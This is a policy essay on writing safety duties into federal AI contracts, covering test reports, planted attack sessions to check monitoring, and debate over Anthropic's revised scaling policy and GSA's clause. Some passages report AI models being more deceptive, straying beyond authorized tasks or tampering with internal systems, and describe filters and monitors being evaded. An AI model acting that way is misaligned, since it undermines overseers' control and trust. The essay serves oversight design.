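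The evaluation report gives the model's version number, the tools it had, the version of Test Set A, the attempts per task, the computing budget and the result for every task. It also lists any task the laboratory left out and explains why. Otherwise a reader could mistake 45 successes out of 80 completed tasks for a score safely under 50. The military's safety assessment report includes a statement on whether the system is ready for the next step, and the agency could ask the risk owner to sign a similar statement. The risk owner would then have to take a position on using the model, which the laboratory only measures.

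Safeguard test results need the same details, plus the filter's settings. A developer could test a strict setting and then deploy a looser one because users complained about refusals.

Incident notices work best in two steps. Within one business day, the developer reports what happened, when, and whether the function is still on. A full report on the cause and the correction follows within 15 business days. With a single deadline, the agency would either wait too long for the news or get a guess about the cause. The contract should define an incident, for example as any unauthorized access to a network through the function, any theft of the model's weights, or any safeguard outage of more than an hour. The one-day period should run from the first alert in the developer's logs, for the same reason the trigger deadlines run from the date on the laboratory's report.

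An agency needs notice of a change before it happens to be able to act on it. The General Services Administration's AI clause allows seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In the fictional purchase, the laboratory has to test any successor before it enters service, so the developer gives notice 20 business days ahead.

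### What agencies already have to obtain

Two memoranda signed by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, already govern what civilian agencies ask of AI vendors. Neither applies to national security systems, although the later one encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

The earlier memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers AI purchases from planning to closeout, including privacy, data rights and the risk of depending on a single vendor. Its rules on testing and monitoring are the most useful for safety duties. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly, for instance every quarter. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that it has defined, and the vendor should not have access to that data, just as Test Set A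 is kept secret. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must oversee them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and may not stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

M-26-04 is mostly about documents and has a different purpose, which is to carry out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". That order requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to request four things in every solicitation for such a model: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback. A card is the developer's summary of a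 model, and often covers its training, known risks and test scores. Agencies can also request other information if they need it, such as the results of bias tests, but the request should focus on actions directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality.

The Department of Energy's instruction includes a complete contract clause based on M-26-04. None of the three texts specifically requires a frontier safety framework or a test for dangerous capabilities:

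| Document | Vought, M-25-22 | Vought, M-26-04 | Department of Energy clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | Safety policies that affect the model's behavior, on request |
| Evaluation report | Vendor's test procedures; reproducible results if the vendor runs the tests | Model, system or data card; bias results if the agency needs more | Yearly check of accuracy and neutrality, with a summary on request |
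| Safeguard test results | No specific requirement | If the agency needs more, what the filters restrict and how the vendor tests for bias | Description of red-teaming, on request |
| Incident notice | No specific requirement | Channel for user feedback | Summaries of user complaints, on request |
| Change notice | Agencies should consider requiring notice before new features | Agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures | Advance written notice, with no number of days |

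The remedies in the Energy Department's clause are much firmer than its duties. The contractor agrees that compliance is a condition of acceptance and payment. If it fails to correct a problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions and record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation. But most of the useful documents are due only "upon request", so a contractor that has sent nothing is not in breach unless the department has asked for them. Other duties depend on imprecise terms such as "reasonably designed" and "promptly". A drafter could keep the remedies almost unchanged and set a due date for each document. A separate right to request more would still be useful, because nobody can foresee every question.

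M-26-04 also expires on December 11, 2027, two years after Vought issued it, unless the budget office decides otherwise. An agency that wants framework documents should require them in its own contract rather than rely on the memorandum. It will probably get more from the developer than from a reseller.

Buyers now have some practice at this. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued three templates for carrying out M-26-04 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In one, the office that needs the product selects the information it wants. The other two provide standard wording for requesting the documents from bidders and contract language for the statement of work. Each military department or defense agency can tailor the templates to the risk of a purchase. The same templates could include a row for a safety framework, although the policy behind them is about bias.

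### Four checks on a document

When a document arrives, the contracting officer has to know whether it is on time, complete, consistent with the evidence and adequate in substance. These checks require different people, and the laboratory's report of March 1, with its score of 57, can serve as an example for each.

The contracting officer can check the date herself. She or her representative can also check completeness, as long as the contract lists what the report must contain. If the contract asks only for "a report on cyber capabilities", even completeness becomes a technical question.

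She can partly check consistency herself. She can compare the version number in the report with the one the agency's service displays, and count the successful tasks to see whether there are 57. She would need an engineer to read the session logs to find out whether the model's network tools were switched on during the test.

A procurement official can't be expected to judge whether 100 tasks are enough, or whether a filter that stops 95% of attack requests offers real protection. Judging adequacy takes an expert. In its proposal for federal oversight, Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related distinction between compliance assurance, which means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance, which means checking whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. The group would eventually let accredited private firms help with compliance assurance,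 but would never let the government delegate adequacy assurance. Those federal standards don't exist yet, so an agency has to set its own.

The agency should settle most questions before award. Its experts debate the filter, agree on 95% and put that number in the contract. The contracting officer can then compare a result of 91% with the required 95% without technical expertise. If a question has to stay open, such as whether the correction after an incident is good enough, the contract should say which office will answer it, how quickly, and what happens in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes halting development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. In the fictional purchase, the function could stay off. Too many open questions would bring back the vagueness that the clause was meant to remove, so the example has only one.

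The acceptance test for an evaluation report should cover the report's quality, not the score. A careful report that shows 57 successes is bad news, but it still meets the agency's order. If the contracting officer had to reject it for the score, the developer could not deliver what the contract requires, and she would be rejecting her best evidence. For the filter report, however, the developer promised a result, so a rate of 91% is a reason to reject it.

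With these tests in place, "received" in paragraphs 4 and 5 becomes "accepted". The contracting officer could then keep the function off by not reviewing a record, so the agency gives her five business days to reject it with reasons. If she doesn't, the record counts as accepted. An accepted record counts from the day she received it, so her review time can't make the developer late. If the developer delivered its new filter report on Friday, April 9, the function would be back on by the end of April 16 unless she found a fault.

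### The deliverables table

The table below lists what the developer must provide under the fictional clause. It adds monthly updates for three of the logs because the original clause required each record only once, so the developer could have stopped reviewing sessions the day after delivery.

| Duty | Document | Due date | Acceptance test | Ground for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a framework | Dated copy with index | With the offer | Index covers every duty in the contract | A duty has no entry, or the entry leads to unrelated text |
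| Keep a risk owner in post | Signed delegation | Before first use | Owner and deputy can each suspend the function alone | No deputy, or the power needs someone's consent |
| Test the model | Laboratory report on Test Set A | 10 business days after the report's date; 2 if the score is at least 50 | Correct model, tools, test version, attempts and budget; all 100 results | Missing result, wrong version or incorrect total |
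| Report the trigger | Notice from the risk owner | 2 business days after the report's date | Gives the score and model version | Differs from the laboratory's report |
| Verify users | Identity-check log | Before wider access and within 30 days of the report's date; then monthly | Entry for every account in the agency's login data | An account with no identity check |
| Filter attacks | Laboratory report on Test Set B | Before wider access and within 30 days of the report's date | At least 95% blocked, at the settings in service | Lower rate or different settings |
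| Review flagged sessions | Session-review log | Before wider access and within 30 days of the report's date; then monthly | Review of every flagged session within 24 hours | Late or missing review |
| Protect the weights | Access log | Before wider access and within 30 days of the report's date; then monthly | Two employees approved each access | An access with fewer than two approvals |
| Report incidents | First notice, then full report | 1 business day after the first alert; 15 for the full report | Required facts; security office finds the correction adequate | Missing fact, or a written finding that the correction is inadequate |
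| Announce changes | Change notice | 20 business days before a successor enters service | Names the new version and the test date | No test date, or a date after the successor enters service |

A contracting officer can apply most of these tests with a calendar, the contract and the agency's own data. The main exception is the correction after an incident, which the agency's security office has to assess. She would also want technical help to confirm the filter's settings and check that the access log is complete.

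### The surveillance plan

For each duty in the table, the quality assurance surveillance plan specifies who in the government checks the work, how, and how often. In M-25-22, Vought recommends such plans for AI purchases, partly because agencies have trouble defining good performance measures before issuing a solicitation. He adds that government staff should be ready to take a more active part in monitoring.

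In the fictional purchase, the representative puts every due date in a calendar and checks each report on the day it is due. She looks at the login data on the day after any suspension should have started. Once a year, she asks the risk owner to repeat the drill. The developer doesn't owe the government this plan. If an agency needs the developer's cooperation, for example to see session logs, it must get that right in the contract.

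The agency can't read everything. Suppose that the session-review log for one month has 1,200 entries and an engineer has time to reread a random sample. If the developer's reviewers wrongly cleared a share *p* of the sessions, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one mistake is about

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the sessions contain mistakes, a sample of 10 has about a 40% chance of catching at least one, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. The plan should state the sample size in advance, because otherwise the engineer will tend to review fewer sessions when busy.

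### A complete log of weak monitoring

Suppose the developer's session-review log arrives on March 29, two days early. During March, the monitoring system flagged three sessions, and a human reviewed each within 24 hours. The log is complete and agrees with the monitoring data, so the contracting officer has to accept it under the acceptance criteria in the table.

But the monitoring system may have flagged only three sessions because the developer set it to flag almost nothing. Hundreds of agency sessions could have included attack requests that no human saw. The developer may have done this in good faith, to reduce expensive false alarms. Rereading a sample of the log wouldn't reveal the missed sessions, because the log doesn't include them.

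The Department of Defense standard requires programs to verify that a safety measure is in place and also to validate that it works. Its optional task for safety verification has contractors consider induced or simulated failures. The agency can do the same by having the laboratory plant sessions in the service from test accounts, aimed at a practice network. The developer knows that this will happen, but not when or from which accounts. The acceptance test for the log then gets a second part:

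> The laboratory plants 40 attack sessions and 200 harmless ones. The monitoring system flags at least 36 of the attacks and no more than 10 of the harmless sessions. Reviewers identify every flagged attack as an attack within 24 hours.

If the system flagged only 9 of the 40 attacks, the contracting officer could reject the log without having to judge the monitoring herself. The harmless sessions are necessary because the developer could otherwise pass by flagging everything, and its reviewers would soon start skimming the flagged sessions. The agency has replaced a record of activity with what Campos and colleagues call a control indicator. It could do the same for the identity-check log by having the laboratory try to open accounts with false documents.

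Planted sessions cost money, and they test the monitoring only against attacks the laboratory thought of. They also can't show whether the agency chose the right safeguards. MIL-STD-882E ranks safety measures from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered protections, installing warnings, and relying on procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against using procedures and training alone. In the fictional clause, the filter is an engineered protection and the monitoring system is a kind of warning, but identity checks and human review are largely procedures. If the laboratory kept finding ways past the filter, the agency would do better to remove some of the model's network tools than to require another log.

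## The case for binding process and disclosure instead of fixed responses

In the fictional purchase, the developer has to switch off a function because its filter blocks 91% of attack requests instead of the required 95%. Supporters of process duties doubt that anyone can judge well in advance how to respond to such a shortfall, so they would require disclosure and leave the response to the developer.

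Anthropic has moved its own framework in this direction. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and the safeguards it had planned for far more capable models might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

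Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

### Firm duties and goals

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December. The whole policy is voluntary. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Until then, these are the main things that Anthropic has undertaken to do, next to those it only aims for or recommends:

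| Subject | Firm duty | Goal or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Keep redactions to a minimum |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as the current ones | Show that misuse has not become significantly more likely |
| Future safeguards | Publish a roadmap and report any missed goals | Meet the roadmap's goals |
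| Outside review of Risk Reports | Obtain one in certain cases | Make full public review a regular practice |
| Delaying a model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Consider a pause in other situations |
| Compliance | Commission an outside check of the main procedures about once a year | None |

A Risk Report must cover the threats Anthropic considered, its test results, its safeguards and the risk that remains. Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also either follow the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next Risk Report. A company can satisfy this "comply or explain" duty by changing course and giving its reasons.

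The duty to obtain an outside review is narrow. It applies if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, for instance because it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

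The two situations that call for a delay also involve highly capable models. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

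The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but they can be specific. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to look for such flaws. The target date was January 1, 2027, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6. That is some evidence that a nonbinding goal can get work done, although Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and graded the result.

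### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of the new policy. His own reasons for it, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), differ somewhat from the company's. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one partial success. It required strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable.

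People at Anthropic generally understood the next level to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought their models could plausibly reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He opposed a pause by Anthropic alone because he expected competitors to treat it as an opportunity and the public to see it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger was unclear.

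Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgment about risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so its staff felt enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed one. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but the calls were getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this conclusion was increasingly difficult to support and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

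Karnofsky complains more broadly that rigid duties misdirect effort. He suspects that the focus on stopping theft of the model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work. People who must carry out a rule they find unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. The company's log includes a small example of a rigid rule, a three-month deadline for evaluations. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round three days late because its teams were improving the tests, and it then extended the interval to six months.

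Reporting can influence a company even when it doesn't prescribe a specific response. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky noticed that staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Anthropic could still make changes that increased risk, but having to explain them was a deterrent.

Some of this argument is weaker for a federal contract. The old policy could have stopped Anthropic's development of new models, whereas the fictional clause suspends one function for one customer, so the developer has much less reason to deny that its model met the trigger. An independent laboratory also does the scoring. Karnofsky himself thinks a specific list of safeguards is sensible when people have a good idea of what should be on it. Identity checks and a filter with a measured block rate probably meet that condition,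 but protection against the best-resourced state attackers does not.

His concern about rigidity applies more strongly to contracts, however, because a contractor can't drop a bad term on its own.

### The objections and the replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on and argues that the new version of the policy contains only statements of intent. He credits Anthropic with admitting this before it had to act on the old pledge, and he doesn't think it should have paused just because it once said it would. But he thinks the reversal will make it harder for anyone to trust what AI companies say they will do later.

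Much of the dispute is about what the old policy meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One employee he quoted, Evan Hubinger, answered that he had only been describing where the policy's lines were, not claiming that they would never move. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was more binding than that. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that he and his colleagues had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound ironclad, but still thought the new policy was better.

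A contract would resolve most of this dispute, whether it required the developer to publish reports or to switch something off. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on a developer's own policy, but only a weak reason to avoid process duties in a contract.

A second objection from Mowshowitz does apply to contracts. He doubts that a company will invest enough in safeguards if the worst consequence of missing a goal is looking bad. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly by making a goal public and giving it the support of the company's leaders. He also thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews are still strong incentives. He calls the strength of the new roadmap an open question, and one early success on a goal Anthropic chose itself doesn't settle it.

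Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that without clear thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Version 3.4 partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold, but in most cases the policy doesn't specify what must happen next.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published a more favorable assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and honored it, it might have fallen behind. If it had kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which let it relax its safeguards when competitors had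 weaker ones, it would have had an incentive to play down the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund also value the reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Karnofsky answers that outside review is new and risky for the company. A reviewer with access to secrets could criticize it unfairly, and the company could hardly defend itself without revealing those secrets. He adds that suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find. He agrees that the review requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability.

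Anthropic has since partly met the objection. Version 3.2 lets the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. He also calls for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. Anthropic's leaders evidently accept some fixed limits if their competitors have to observe them too. A solicitation can set such shared limits on a small scale, although it can't bind a competitor that doesn't bid.

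Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will copy the looser commitments and skip the reporting. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders will compare the reports and pressure companies whose reports are poor, but he admits that nothing in the policy's text forces a report to be good. A contract can at least allow the government to reject an incomplete report.

### What disclosure and discretion have produced

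The August 2026 Risk Report is the best evidence that a reporting duty can bring out unwelcome facts. Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors' conversations with its models, and it downgraded a verdict from its February report (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It also raised its rating for the risk that a model might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). The company also revealed two unreleased models, one of which its staff were using heavily.

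An if-then term about a single product would probably not have revealed any of this. But the filter gap had already lasted 11 months when the company responsible disclosed it to the public. A buyer with the right to run its own tests might have found a similar gap in its own service much sooner.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

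The decision shows that a developer may hold back a commercially important model when no customer has a contractual right to demand it. It also illustrates a weakness of fixed terms. The fictional clause is triggered by hacking ability, so it would not have covered a model that was no better at hacking but more inclined to deceive its users.

The delay is weaker evidence that a company should decide each case as it arises. By Jain's account, the model missed a standard the company already had, so the decision looks rather like an internal if-then commitment. An outsider could confirm that the model didn't come out in October, but to check the rest she would have needed the standard as it stood before the tests, the full results and a dated record of who made the decision. She would also have needed results from the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, to see whether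 the model had improved or the standard had changed. A delay is easy to notice, but a release that should have been delayed may look like any other, so a buyer can't judge from one known case of restraint how often discretion works.

### The fictional clause with process duties

A contract could require the records that were missing in that case. In the fictional purchase, the laboratory would still run Test Set A, and the developer would still report a score of 50 or more within two business days. The following terms would replace paragraphs 4 and 5, which now limit access and require a suspension:

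> (a) The developer delivers a risk report to the contracting officer every six months, and within 30 days of the date of any laboratory report with a score of at least 50. (b) Each risk report covers cyberattacks and any other severe risk the developer has identified. It gives the test results, the safeguards in use, the developer's estimate of the remaining risk, and its decision on whether to keep the function on, with reasons. It also lists the safeguards the developer plans to keep or add, with a date for each addition. (c) If the developer departs from that plan, it delivers a written reason within ten business days. (d) On the day it delivers a risk report, the developer sends an unredacted copy to an agency-approved reviewer, who sends a written assessment directly to the contracting officer within 30 days.

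The clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in several places. It names cyberattacks because a developer's usual report may not cover them in the way the agency needs, and version 3.4 of the policy still has no cyber threshold. The clause also fixes the reporting interval, which Anthropic can vary between three and six months. The developer must explain a departure within ten business days because the next report might be almost half a year away. Every report goes to the reviewer, so the developer can't avoid a review by concluding that its model isn't capable enough to need one.

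The agency could borrow Anthropic's criteria for the reviewer's qualifications. Anthropic's reviewers need experience with how evaluations can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and they shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI developers.

As before, the laboratory's report of March 1, 2027, shows a score of 57, and by March 31 the filter blocks 91% of attack requests. The developer delivers its risk report that day. The developer considers the remaining risk acceptable because the agency has vetted its own employees, so it keeps the function on and lets another office use it. It plans to have the filter block 95% of attack requests by June 1. The report contains everything the contract requires, and the contracting officer accepts it.

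On April 30 the reviewer writes that 91% is too low. The developer disagrees and changes nothing, which the contract allows. On June 1 the filter blocks 93%. On June 10 the developer explains that a stricter setting would have interrupted too much legitimate work. The developer has kept every promise in the clause, although the function would have been off since March 31 under the original paragraph 5. If the developer had missed June 1 and sent no explanation by June 15, it would have been in breach.

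### What the buyer can check and what it gives up

Some of these duties are as easy to check as anything in an if-then term, while others are checkable only on the surface:

| Duty | What the contracting officer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver risk reports on time | Date of delivery | Nothing |
| Include the required contents | Whether each item is there | Whether the analysis is sound |
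| Send the report to the reviewer | Date, and whether the two copies match apart from redactions | Whether the reviewer has seen everything relevant |
| Explain departures | Whether each missed date has an explanation | Whether the reason is good, and whether the developer has reported every departure |
| Choose adequate safeguards | Whether the developer has made and explained a choice | Whether the choice is right |

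The second row could cause the most trouble. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend) on claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". A contracting officer can confirm that the claim is there, but not that it is true, and a company with good writers could probably satisfy the contents list without doing good work. The outside reviewer helps only by offering a second opinion, which the officer has no contractual power to enforce.

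The buyer mainly gives up a guaranteed response. After a bad result, the agency could tell its own staff to stop using the function, or it could negotiate for a better filter. But it would do so after the score was known, which fixed terms are meant to avoid. Paragraph 9, which treats a missing laboratory report as if the model had met the trigger, would also lose most of its effect, since the trigger would lead only to another report. The agency would also find it harder to compare bids.

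In return, the agency would learn about risks that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract, and the developer could improve its safeguards without asking for an amendment. The agency could also combine the two approaches, keeping the original paragraphs 4 and 5 for the four safeguards it understands and using the risk report for everything else. Anthropic's policy is similar in that it combines a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons with wide discretion over later safeguards. Combining the approaches would take more work than using either alone. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and someone at the agency would have to read one like it twice a year.

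## The case for keeping these duties out of contracts

Both versions of the fictional clause assume that the developer will sign the contract and that a purchasing contract is a sensible place for a safety rule. Suppliers mostly dispute the first assumption, on commercial grounds. Some lawyers dispute the second because they think public rules should come from Congress. Answering one objection would not answer the other.

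### Terms that only the government wants

Since the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress has pushed agencies to buy commercial products on commercial terms. Under the codified FAR, a contract for a commercial service should, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that carry out a law or executive order or that fit customary commercial practice. A contracting officer who wants a term that conflicts with customary practice needs a waiver and must explain why that practice doesn't meet the agency's needs.

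Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the budget office's two AI memoranda require a safety framework, so a drafter would probably have to show that each duty is customary or ask for a waiver. Publishing a framework is now common among large developers, but sending one customer a monthly log of identity checks is not.

The rule exists largely to control cost. A company can spread the cost of a standard term over thousands of customers, but if only one customer wants a term, that customer pays for it or the company declines the sale. *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group of firms that sell to the government, described how this might happen with AI. A draft clause gave the government ownership of any improvement made specifically for it. Companies would have had to track which customer paid for which improvement, and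 those that depend on reusing their technology might have stayed away, leaving fewer bidders and higher prices. The group expected government AI to become "slower to deliver, costlier to maintain, and less competitive over time".

The fictional clause has a similar problem, because every successor model needs a laboratory test and 20 business days' notice. If the developer updates its commercial model every month, the agency will always be about a month behind. Its staff might be using a model with a security flaw that the developer has fixed for everyone else, so the delay could be a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

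These predictions come from companies that would rather not have the extra terms, but they may still be right. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has since put its own AI clause into force after two drafts. The clause's history shows which terms suppliers opposed and which they ended up with.

### GSA's clause, from March to October

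GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026, as part of a planned update to its Schedule contracts. It gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to April 3. Wiley Rein pointed out in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that Schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard license, but the draft did not mention vendors' standard terms.

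GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define the phrase. It banned foreign AI components and gave the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose. It made the contractor responsible for the conduct of every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even indirectly.

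GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including a license limited to the contract's own purposes and protection for trade secrets. After more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. The terms that matter most here changed as follows:

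| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts under which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Due diligence, with separate duties for four roles | Best efforts at due diligence; duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
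| Notice of violations | No general duty | Any known non-adherence, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | Reasonable efforts |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

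An objection to the 72-hour notice improved the text. In August, the same trade group's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) pointed out that "any known non-adherence" would include a trivial paperwork error. Contracting officers would have received a stream of notices and might have missed the important ones. The final text requires notice only of material violations, although someone now has to decide which violations are material.

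Suppliers also disagreed about who should carry the duties. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and exempt most companies that deliver a finished service. Nvidia argued that a publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see government data and should have no duties. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for a model it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Each position is reasonable on its own, but if GSA had accepted all three, an agency that bought an open-weight model on a commercial platform might have found that no supplier had any duties to it.

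GSA mostly followed Nvidia's principle that obligations should follow the data. This works well for protecting data but is a poor basis for safety duties. A model gets its hacking ability from training, and the company that trained it might never handle the agency's data, because a cloud provider can run the model instead. Under the final text, that developer could fall outside the duties that pass down to subcontractors, even though it knows the most about the model's dangerous capabilities.

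### What a contracting officer can check in the final text

The final clause is about data, but besides the 72-hour notice it contains several terms that an official with a calendar could apply:

- The contractor's seven-day notice of weakened safety guardrails is also due when a change materially increases bias or degrades performance. It covers the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm it found.
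- Before it replaces a model, the contractor makes reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version.
- If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor passes on that company's notice within five business days of receiving it.
- At the end of the contract, it deletes the government's data and documents the deletion.

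In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) describes most of these terms and recommends them to private buyers. He warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access, and that the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it after it has happened.

The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. These tests can cover safety, and the government can suspend use of the model at any time, as Will reported. An agency could probably have Test Set A run under this clause today and stop using the model if it scored 57. The agency would not get the developer's promise to add the four safeguards, or the records that prove they work. Still, the existing clause covers part of what the fictional one requires, so the fictional clause would add fewer government-only terms than it first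 appears to.

The commercial objection is also weaker where the market already does something similar. Zava mentions that Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its models on November 30. A 30-day period for comparing two versions would fit within that notice. The evaluation period and the seven-day notice were in the March draft and remained after two rounds of criticism. Suppliers won their biggest concessions on scope, ownership and responsibility for other companies, which suggests that they accept a specific deadline more readily than an open-ended liability.

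Nobody can yet say whether the clause has driven suppliers away, because it has been mandatory for less than seven weeks. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, welcomed many of the changes but still thought parts of the text could keep technology companies out of the government market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### When the developer has signed nothing

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller, or from an integrator that builds the model into a larger product. The government's contract is then with that company. The developer has a separate agreement with that company, usually on standard terms, and has no contractual duties to the agency.

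Suppose the agency in the fictional purchase had bought access this way, and on March 31 the filter blocked only 91% of attack requests. The contracting officer would have a sound claim against the reseller and could refuse to pay it. The reseller might be able to close the agency's accounts, but it couldn't improve the filter or see who has had access to the model's weights. The risk owner works for another company and wouldn't have to respond to the reseller.

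The usual way to bind a contractor's suppliers is a flow-down, a term the contractor must repeat in its agreements with them. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, this doesn't work with the major AI providers, because they won't negotiate their standard terms and don't sign compliance statements for individual contracts. A reseller that accepts the duty anyway takes on a risk it can't control, and will either raise its price or hope that nobody checks whether the duty is met.

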